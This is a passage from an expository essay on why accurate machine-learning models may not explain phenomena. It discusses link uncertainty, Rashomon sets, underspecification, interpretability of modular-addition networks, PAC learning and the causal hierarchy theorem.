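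|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| 5 | False | 100 | 1 | 10 | 111 |
| 50 | True | 100 | 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 50 | False | 100 | 1 | 1 | 102 |
| 500 | True | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 500 | False | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 101.1 |

With fewer than 50 patients per group, we can expect the false model to predict better. It is still useless for deciding whether to prescribe the drug, because it implies that the drug and the placebo have the same effect.

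According to Shmueli, leaving out a real influence tends to improve predictions when the data are noisy, the influence is small, the sample is small, or the variables are strongly correlated. When a classifier's predictions are scored only as right or wrong, its error isn't a simple sum of bias and variance terms, but a simpler model can still be more accurate for the same reason.

Even when data are limited, a complex model sometimes predicts better than a simple one. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a pattern called double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the network can fit every training example, and often falls again beyond that size. The best predictor may therefore be far simpler than the true process or far too complicated for anyone to follow.

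### The prediction-explanation fallacy

In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (2024), Marco Del Giudice gives that name to the mistake researchers make when they build a model to predict as well as possible and then use it to explain, without considering that the two aims can conflict. An example would be concluding from the trial of five patients per group that the drug doesn't work, because the model without it predicts better.

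Del Giudice gives several reasons why this goes wrong. Engineers often bias predictive models on purpose to reduce their variance, for example by shrinking coefficients towards zero. If two causes are strongly correlated, such a method may keep one and drop the other, and a reader could easily assume the dropped one is irrelevant. Other models are too complicated to interpret, and models that predict equally well can suggest conflicting explanations.

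Predictive models are still useful to scientists. If a model can predict an outcome from certain inputs, those inputs contain information about the outcome, and finding that out can be a discovery in itself, as it was with the retina. But the way the model uses that information need not match the process that produces the outcome.

### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon. Sullivan considers opacity, the inability to see how the model works, a lesser problem. Räz and Beisbart reply that opacity does hinder understanding, unless "understanding" means something rather weak.

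Sullivan starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins, representing people of different races, sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. People can learn from this without tracking a particular coin, or even knowing whether Schelling used a computer. At first, they lacked evidence that such preferences affect where real people live. The model could begin to explain actual segregation only after later research provided some limited evidence of this.

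Räz and Beisbart don't think this example carries over to neural networks. Schelling chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, but a network's rule comes out of training and nobody can state it. Not knowing what kind of rule moves the coins is a much larger gap in understanding than not knowing where one coin went.

Sullivan agrees that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs, but thinks engineers know more than that about neural networks. They know how they trained a network, and they can produce saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most affected its answer. Räz and Beisbart respond that each map covers only one image. They also cite experiments in which some widely used saliency methods failed a basic test, which requires the maps to change when researchers scramble the model's weights.

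The most important part of the argument is a comparison of three networks that Sullivan considers equally opaque:

- A network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Deep Patient, which predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty is higher.
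- A network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its makers took the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so link uncertainty is very high.

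Sullivan concludes that the networks differ in how much they help people understand because their links to the evidence differ. This is convincing, but comparing equally opaque models can't show that opacity makes no difference. Räz and Beisbart make much the same objection.

Räz and Beisbart accept that the network Deep Patient contributes to understanding in a weak sense. It shows that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia better than earlier methods did, and it may suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. In the stronger sense, understanding why a patient developed schizophrenia requires something close to the actual explanation, which the network doesn't provide.

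### Accurate models that contain no known explanation

Beisbart develops this objection by asking what argument a network's prediction amounts to. A weather network takes today's measurements and predicts tomorrow's. As far as anyone knows, the argument is that today's measurements have certain values, that tomorrow's weather depends on them in the way the network calculates, and that tomorrow's weather will therefore be as predicted. The second step isn't a known law, and it doesn't describe a cause or a mechanism. The network may contain an explanation in some form, but its users can't tell.

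Traditional weather simulations are also too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, but their programmers built them on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Meteorologists therefore know that the simulations contain physical laws.

Beisbart discusses a study in which a network trained on the orbits of planets recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws, so the network started with much of the explanation.

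According to Beisbart, link uncertainty can be low even when there is no explanation. Scientists may have strong evidence that a model tracks real correlations without knowing whether it contains anything that would explain them. Similarly, the barometer's connection with storms is very well documented, but the barometer does not explain why storms occur.

The disagreement depends partly on what the link is supposed to connect. If low link uncertainty only means good evidence that the predictions are right, it isn't enough for an explanation. If it means evidence that the features a model uses also produce the phenomenon, people have to find out which features those are, and the model's opacity is again an obstacle. Doctors can explain why a mole needs a biopsy largely because dermatologists worked out the warning signs without the network. Nobody has comparable knowledge about sex differences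 in the retina.

But Sullivan is right that people don't always have to look inside a model. Beisbart describes a study in which researchers ran a climate model learned from data twice, once with the human influence on the Earth's energy balance and once without. The model reproduced the observed warming only with the human influence included. This supports the conclusion that people caused at least part of the warming, provided that the model has the correlations right and leaves out no other relevant cause. Researchers need to know a good deal about the climate to judge whether those conditions hold, but not much about the model's internal workings.

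### Whether accuracy costs understanding

Chirimuuta argues that, in some fields, scientists have to choose between models that predict well and models that help them understand. Her examples include programs that read signals from the brain's motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic arm. An early method assumes that each brain cell fires most strongly for movement in one direction, and adds up the directions according to how strongly the cells are firing. If a "down" cell is very active and a "left" cell is moderately active, a person can tell that the arm will move down and slightly to the left. The method also wrongly assumes, among other things, that the cells' preferred directions are evenly distributed. A neural network moved the cursor to its targets faster than a more advanced version of this method, but the network's users can't roughly forecast the movement from the cells' activity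 in the same way.

Chirimuuta thinks better tools for inspecting networks wouldn't remove the conflict. Even if scientists could write out the function a network computes, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what a change would do. She concludes that understanding doesn't always require a true model, since a simplified one may be false and still help people grasp how a system works.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that understanding a model is different from using it to understand a phenomenon. They imagine a system with five interacting factors. Bob perfectly understands his model, which adds up two quantities, but it predicts badly. Alice's model approximates all five factors. She forgets one of them and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes, but she still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better, although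 she only partly understands her model.

The example shows that a complicated model can be more helpful than a simple one. But this depends on Alice's quantities corresponding to the real factors, and people usually don't know whether a trained network's quantities do. If her model had used five barometers, she might have predicted just as well and understood very little. Crook and Kästner say that whether complex models lead to deeper understanding is an empirical question.

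A more persuasive example comes from research on working memory. Researchers trained some networks with short-term synaptic plasticity, in which connections briefly change strength after use, and others without it. Both kinds remembered items despite distractions, but the networks with plasticity tolerated the loss of connections better, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. Because the researchers had designed the feature they varied, they could learn what it did without interpreting the other weights. The comparison was a real intervention on the networks, but it supports a claim about the brain only by resemblance, and confirming that claim would take experiments on brains.

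### Understanding inside the network

Freeborn asks whether a network itself can understand something, not just help people understand it, and proposes a definition that doesn't require language or consciousness. By this definition, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without merely memorising examples, the model has stable connections to the thing, and the system can use the model to work out the property.

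In one of Freeborn's examples, a network had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It trained on 60% of the possible pairs. For a long time it got almost all of those pairs right but most of the others wrong. Then its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Analysis of its outputs showed that they had come to depend on the sum of the two numbers, as the rule requires. Freeborn counts this as a clear case of understanding, though only of this narrow task.

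Most networks fall short of what Freeborn calls the ideal of scientific understanding. Newton's laws, by contrast, use symbols that people can inspect, cover both cannonballs and planets, and let physicists derive the shape of planetary orbits from something more basic. Networks tend to represent the world in variables that don't match the natural ones, and to combine many rules that each work in a limited range. Freeborn calls this "fractured understanding". It would explain why some networks do very well on some cases and fail on others that look no harder.

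The definition is deliberately weak. Freeborn describes causal understanding, which would require correct predictions about interventions, as a stronger kind but doesn't develop it. Even if a network meets the definition, its user may understand no more than before, because the user still has to find the regularity in the weights and express it in a form people can use.

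## Why many different rules fit the same labels

Suppose a clinic asks every patient ten yes/no questions and wants to use the answers to classify patients as ill or healthy. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A rule assigns one of the two classes to each set, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. If doctors correctly label 900 of the sets, they eliminate every rule that disagrees with a label. Each of the other 124 sets could still be in either class, so 2^124 rules, or about 2 × 10^37, fit all the labels.

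For any one of the unlabelled sets, exactly half of these functions output "ill" and half "healthy", so the labels alone give no reason to prefer either answer. To make a prediction, a learning method must favour some functions over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. For example, the bias might be an assumption that patients with nearly identical answers usually belong to the same class. This is often sensible, but the 900 labels don't imply it.

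### Different procedures for one function

Labelling all 1,024 sets would settle which function is correct, but not how a classifier computes it. Take the function "exactly one of A and B", which engineers call XOR, for "exclusive or". Here are two circuits for it:

- Circuit 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- Circuit 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Circuit 1 | A and not B | B and not A | Circuit 2 |
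|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The circuits agree on every input, so no labelled dataset could distinguish them. An engineer could tell them apart by damaging them. If the part of Circuit 1 that computes "A and B" sticks at 0, the circuit wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on. Circuit 2 has no such part, but if its "A and not B" part sticks at 0, it gives the wrong answer only when A is on and B is off.

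### What the learning guarantee covers

Valiant's theory, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, explains how learning can work even though many different functions fit the same labels.

Suppose a learner considers only a finite set of rules, H, fixed before it receives any data. It gets m examples, drawn at random from the same population as future cases, and picks a rule from H that fits all of them. If

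m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it picks will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases.

In the proof, a rule counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is below |H| · e^(−εm). The formula gives the number of examples that brings this bound down to δ.

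If H contains 2^20 rules (about a million) and we want at most 5% error (ε = 0.05) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, or 370 examples. If H instead contained every function of the clinic's ten questions, the formula would require 14,288 examples, although there are only 1,024 possible cases. Few examples are enough only because the learner excluded most functions in advance.

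The guarantee limits the chosen rule's error but not its form. Thousands of rules in H might fit the 370 examples, and the guarantee applies to all of them. Two of them could each be wrong on a different 5% of cases, and so disagree on 10%. The proof also doesn't depend on what the rules are about, so it would work just as well if every rule in H predicted storms from barometer readings.

For neural networks, the formula usually overestimates the number of examples needed by too much to be useful. The small MNIST network described earlier has 79,510 parameters. If a computer stores each as a 32-bit number, H could have 2^2,544,320 members, and the formula would require about 35 million examples. Such a network classifies most new digits correctly after training on 60,000. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that networks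 perform better on new data than classical theories can guarantee or explain. They argue that a better theory is emerging, and that the regularities it should cover include inductive biases shared by different networks.

### An accurate rule in another form

Sometimes a learner can easily find an accurate rule, but not in the form that people would find informative. Suppose an email is spam if it fits any of three schemes: it contains the word "free" (F) and a link (L), it claims to be urgent (U) and asks for a password (P), or it comes from a stranger (S) and has an attachment (A). The rule has three "and" terms joined by "or":

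(F and L) or (U and P) or (S and A).

Picking one feature from each term in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses, and the same rule becomes:

F and L are both true, U and P are both true, or S and A are both true.

The two versions classify every email the same way. If an email has both F and L, it satisfies all eight clauses, because each clause contains F or L, and the same is true of the other two pairs. If the email has no complete pair, it lacks at least one feature from each, and the clause made up of those missing features is false. But a reader can see the three schemes only in the short version, because none of the eight clauses describes a scheme.

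Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), proved that unless RP = NP, no fast method can reliably learn rules of this kind if it has to give its answer as three "and" terms. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised methods exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found such methods. The result concerns the hardest cases as the number of features grows. With only six features, a computer could try every rule.

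The task is much easier for a learner that may use clauses. It starts with every possible clause about the presence or absence of each of three different features, which gives 160 clauses when there are six features. It then deletes every clause that any spam email in its training set fails to satisfy. The eight correct clauses always remain, because all spam satisfies them. Extra clauses may also remain and make the rule too strict, but further examples tend to remove them.

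The easier form requires more data. With 100 features there are at most 3^300 three-term rules, so by the PAC formula a learner needs 6,684 examples for the same 5% error and 99% confidence. The easier form allows any combination of 1,293,600 possible clauses, so learning it takes about 18 million examples. A dataset can therefore contain enough information to identify an accurate three-term rule even though no known method could find one in a reasonable time.

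### Rashomon sets

Real datasets also allow many models that predict about equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He imagined a statistician choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many of the equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest, although different variables appear to matter in each.

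He saw the same thing in his own experiments. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only its random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Some differences between models are trivial. The 100 middle units of the MNIST network, along with their weights, can be put in about 10^158 different orders without changing its outputs. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given class that predict about equally well on the same data. Its members can also differ in a more important way, by relying on different inputs.

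Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The label is whether a person defaulted on a loan. The researchers trained several kinds of model, then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model's loss rose.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score | Credit inquiries in the last 6 months | Share of credit limit in use |
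|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of uncertainty, which are about two percentage points. Yet someone who examined only the boosted trees would conclude that the outside risk score mattered most, and someone with the logistic regression would choose the share of credit in use. Each would be correct about their own model. Such variables probably overlap in the information they contain, so one can often stand in for another. (Shared causes of the variables raise further problems, which the next section takes up.)

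Equally accurate models can also treat the same applicant differently. Two models that are each correct for 72% of applicants could, in principle, give opposite answers for up to 56% of them. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) includes such differences between individual predictions in its definition of model multiplicity.

Researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set for some simple kinds of model, including small decision trees, but can only sample it for neural networks. Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 good trees for a single dataset about criminal defendants. They also cite work suggesting that the sets are often large because, when outcomes are noisy, the data can't separate good models from slightly better ones. According to *VAR* (2025), finite data make some ambiguity inevitable.

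Breiman's remedy was to combine many models, which can improve accuracy and stability. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that many different combinations may also fit equally well. The Rashomon effect also supports Breiman's case for judging models by their predictions. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it implies statisticians who try to model the process behind their data can't tell which model produced the data.

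### Models that match in testing and diverge in use

Training on the same dataset may produce different rules even when a developer has fixed everything except the random numbers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. This matters when the models behave differently on other data, because the held-out test can't show which one the developer has.

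Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

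A typical pair of copies also disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images, even though their accuracies were almost the same. Pairs disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two copies whose probability estimates were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed markedly in reliability on the new one. The results for a skin-disease network were less clear, since chance could explain much of the variation between patients with different skin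 types.

In another example, the researchers knew the correct form of the model in advance. They simulated an epidemic in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D.

Case counts from this period reveal the difference but not β or D. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, infections grow by a rate of 0.2 a day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2 they grow at the same rate. But in this model, if nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

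1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is about 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. A health official could fit the early cases perfectly and still have no idea how many hospital beds to prepare. A study of how long patients remain infectious would help much more than a more precise count of the same early cases.

*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from biology, comparing two models of the cycle that drives cell division in frog embryos. The detailed model had 13 adjustable parameters. Two of them were the rates at which the cell makes and breaks down the protein cyclin, and about 85% of the pairs of rates tested could produce the observed cycle length if the other 11 parameters changed to compensate. The smaller model replaced most of those parameters with a direct measurement of a switch inside the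 cycle, and only about 2% of the pairs then worked.

If a model's output hardly depends on most of its parameters, that insensitivity can make its forecasts reliable. It also makes a good forecast poor evidence for any particular values of those parameters.

### Modular addition

It's hard to tell whether two networks use different methods for an everyday task, so researchers study networks on small mathematical problems, such as modular addition, the remainder task in Freeborn's example. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks learned this task, with 59 as the divisor, in at least two ways.

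Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. They are easier to follow on a clock with 12 numbers. The "clock" method adds angles. To add 10 and 6, it turns ten-twelfths of a circle and then six-twelfths, and arrives at 4.

The "pizza" method finds the point midway between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, while the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Whenever two numbers add up to 4 on the clock, as both of these pairs do, their midpoint falls on the line through 2 and 8. The lines for different sums divide the circle like cuts through a pizza, and a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

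This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The trained networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

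The methods should also produce different scores. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, multiplied by a whole number to allow for their order on the circle, then the scores for a possible answer c are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza methods both give the correct c the highest score, but in the pizza method the size of the score also depends on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in one network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Another network fitted the clock method better.

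These two networks differed mainly in attention, the part of a network that controls how it combines information from different inputs. Only one could adjust its attention during training. As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks, the evidence shifted from one method to the other. Many other networks got every test case right without arranging the numbers in a clear circle.

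#### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods follow one general strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says, for example, that 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone.

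On this account, neurons narrow the possibilities in a similar way, but each group of candidates contains numbers close together on one of the circles instead of numbers with exactly the same remainder. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with simple wave formulas, many networks of several designs remained fully accurate. The researchers accept that the detailed circuits may still differ, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

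*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, concluding that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, and looked at the signals reaching groups of neurons just after the attention step. If the clock network were adding angles there, the signals should form a circle. In both networks, the signals filled a disc, as midpoints would. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

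This is good evidence against the original description of the clock networks. But the two kinds of network still differed in how strongly their scores depended on the distance between a and b, so the dispute is partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. Another type of network in the same study produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as a version of the same solution, because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc.

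If they are right, training narrows the possible methods much more than the labels do. Nobody could have learned this from the networks' answers, which were all correct. Reaching even this tentative conclusion took more than two years of studying the insides of very small networks.

### Several explanations of one network

Looking inside a network may not show which rule it uses, even when researchers know every weight. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function with the two circuits above. The network was small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively with two common approaches.

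One approach is to find a part of the network that can perform the task on its own, and then interpret its neurons. The researchers found 85 such parts that computed XOR perfectly. When they matched the neurons in each part to logical operations such as "and" and "or", they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 in all.

In the other approach, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change the neurons' activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network.

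The median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons in each middle layer rose from two to five. Networks trained to compute several functions at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, but the researchers never found a network with exactly one interpretation by this approach.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may contain several copies of a calculation. The tests covered tiny networks, but size doesn't seem to remove the problem, since they found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers alone of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

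The network performs only one calculation, which its weights describe exactly. Ambiguity arises when people try to replace the weights with something short enough to understand. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider a more relaxed view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

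### When a preference for simple rules helps

One objection is that learning methods don't choose at random among the rules that fit. Many favour simple rules, so they should tend to find the true rule if it is simple.

A sound mathematical argument supports part of the preference for short rules. Suppose we fix a code for writing down rules before seeing the data, and no rule's code is the beginning of another's. The PAC guarantee then holds for a rule of L bits as if H had 2^L members. A 20-bit rule that fits 370 random examples therefore has at most 5% error, with 99% confidence, even if the code allows rules of any length. There are few short rules, so an inaccurate one is unlikely to fit by luck. But the guarantee covers only error, and it is the same for a false rule as for a true one of the same length.

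How short a rule is also depends on the language used to write it. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of ten switches are on. An engineer can build this with nine XOR gates. Written as "and" terms joined by "or", the same rule takes 512 terms with ten conditions each, and no function of ten switches needs more terms. A learner that tried rules with fewer "and" terms first would reach this one after almost all the others.

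Several equally simple rules may also fit the same labels. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven endpoints that was right about 72% of the time. An equally accurate model added up separate scores for 11 features. The tree works entirely through combinations of features, which the other model ignores. The circuits for XOR are also equally simple if the engineer has a gate for "x and not y", since each then needs three gates. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

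The truth may also be more complicated than the simplest rule that predicts well. In the blood-pressure example, a model that ignored the drug predicted better than the true model when there were few patients. Breiman thought accuracy generally required complexity, and reported that a large collection of decision trees misclassified 3.4% of letters in one dataset, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. Rudin and colleagues disagree for noisy tabular data, where simple models often do just as well. But if simple models are competitive because of the noise, their success isn't evidence that the underlying process is simple, since the noise may be hiding the details.

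A bias towards simplicity can lead a learner to the true rule if that rule is short in the learner's code, the examples include cases where other short rules fail, and the learner can find the rule in the time available. The modular addition networks nearly met these conditions. Waves and circles suit addition that wraps around, the researchers could supply as many of the 3,481 possible pairs as they liked, and every label was correct.

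For most problems, choosing a suitable bias requires some knowledge of the underlying process. The network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation had forces between pairs of bodies built into its design. Nobody can yet do the same for a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs, because nobody knows what kind of rule to expect.

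## Why observed labels do not separate causes from shortcuts

More labelled examples let a learner eliminate more candidate rules. But even an unlimited supply of examples can't show what causes what if they are collected only by observation. A learner could compute exactly how likely each label is for every input and still be unable to predict what would happen if somebody changed the input.

### One table and three causal structures

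Suppose researchers test a very large number of people for a disease and for a protein in the blood. X is 1 if a person's protein level is high and 0 if it is low. Y is 1 if the person is ill and 0 if not. Half the people have a high level. Of these, 90% are ill, compared with 10% of those with a low level.

| | Ill (Y = 1) | Healthy (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High protein (X = 1) | 45% | 5% |
| Low protein (X = 0) | 5% | 45% |

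At least three different processes could produce exactly this table:

- The protein causes the disease. Half of the people happen to have a high level, which raises their risk from 10% to 90%.
- The disease raises the protein. Half of the people happen to fall ill, and the level is then high in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy.
- A gene affects both. Half of the people carry it. Carriers tend to have a high level and to be ill, and other people tend to have neither. If each tendency holds independently in about 94.7% of people, then protein and disease match in 90% of them (0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90).

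The best classifier is the same in every case. It predicts "ill" when the protein level is high and is right 90% of the time on both the training data and held-out people. Its AUROC is also 0.9.

Suppose a company develops one drug that raises the protein level and another that lowers it, and neither has any other effect. Giving everyone one of these drugs is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(X = 1) or do(X = 0), to distinguish it from observing that X is 1 or 0.

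| Process | Ill after do(X = 1) | Ill after do(X = 0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein causes disease | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Disease raises protein | 50% | 50% | none |
| Gene affects both | 50% | 50% | none |

Another experiment, curing the disease, would distinguish the last two processes. The protein level would fall if the disease raises it, but would not change if a gene causes both.

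The real causes may be a mixture. We cannot learn from the table what would have happened to the people with a low level if their level had been high. If all of them would have been ill, do(X = 1) would make 95% of the population ill. If none of them would have been, it would make 45% ill. By the same reasoning, do(X = 0) would leave between 5% and 55% ill. A high level of the protein could therefore raise the illness rate by as much as 90 percentage points or lower it by as much as 10.

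### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions into three layers. Questions about association concern what one observation implies about another, such as how likely a person with a high protein level is to be ill. Questions about intervention concern what would happen if somebody changed the level. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy with a lower level. Training on labelled examples belongs to the layer of association.

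In their framework, a causal model has one assignment for each variable, which sets the variable's value based on other variables and random outside influences. An intervention replaces one assignment with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged.

By the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layer above unanswered for almost any system of this kind. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as essentially a way of stating that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

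Neither more data nor more computing power can close the gap. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how large it can be. In one family of systems, a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but the information needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables.

Observed figures can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which one patient in four has a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the others. The drug helps resistant patients but harms everyone else.

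In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. A classifier that predicts survival should therefore treat the drug as a good sign. But giving the drug to everybody would lower overall survival from 44% to 25%, and giving it to nobody would lower it to 40%. The drug looks so good in the records because the doctors chose well which patients to give it to.

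### What can supply the missing information

The most direct remedy is an experiment. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, the treatment no longer depends on resistance, blood pressure or anything else about the patient. With enough patients, the two groups would show survival rates of about 25% and 40%. Machines can choose experiments too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, then revised the probability of each hypothesis.

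Researchers who can't run an experiment can sometimes use causal assumptions instead. Suppose they know that the doctors' choice depended only on blood pressure and chance. They can then compare patients with similar blood pressure and weight each comparison by the size of the group:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
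| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

These answers are correct, and the researchers needed only the records and one fact about how doctors made decisions. But the table of survival rates can't confirm that fact. If the doctors had also considered how ill each patient looked but not recorded it, the same calculation would still produce two percentages, and both could be wrong. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

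Some assumptions are easy to defend. If researchers measured the protein years before anyone fell ill, the disease probably didn't raise it, unless it had a long hidden stage. The gene would still be a possible explanation.

Data from varied environments can also help. Suppose the researchers visit a second town, where only 20% of people are ill. If the protein causes the disease and high levels are simply rarer in this town, a person with a high level still has a 90% chance of being ill. If the disease raises the protein, the chance drops to 69%. If a gene affects both and has fewer carriers in this town, it drops to 75%. The comparison is this clear only when the towns differ in a single respect, because another difference, such as a different blood test, could produce a similar drop.

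### Richens and Everitt's theorem

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that copes with enough different environments must contain causal information.

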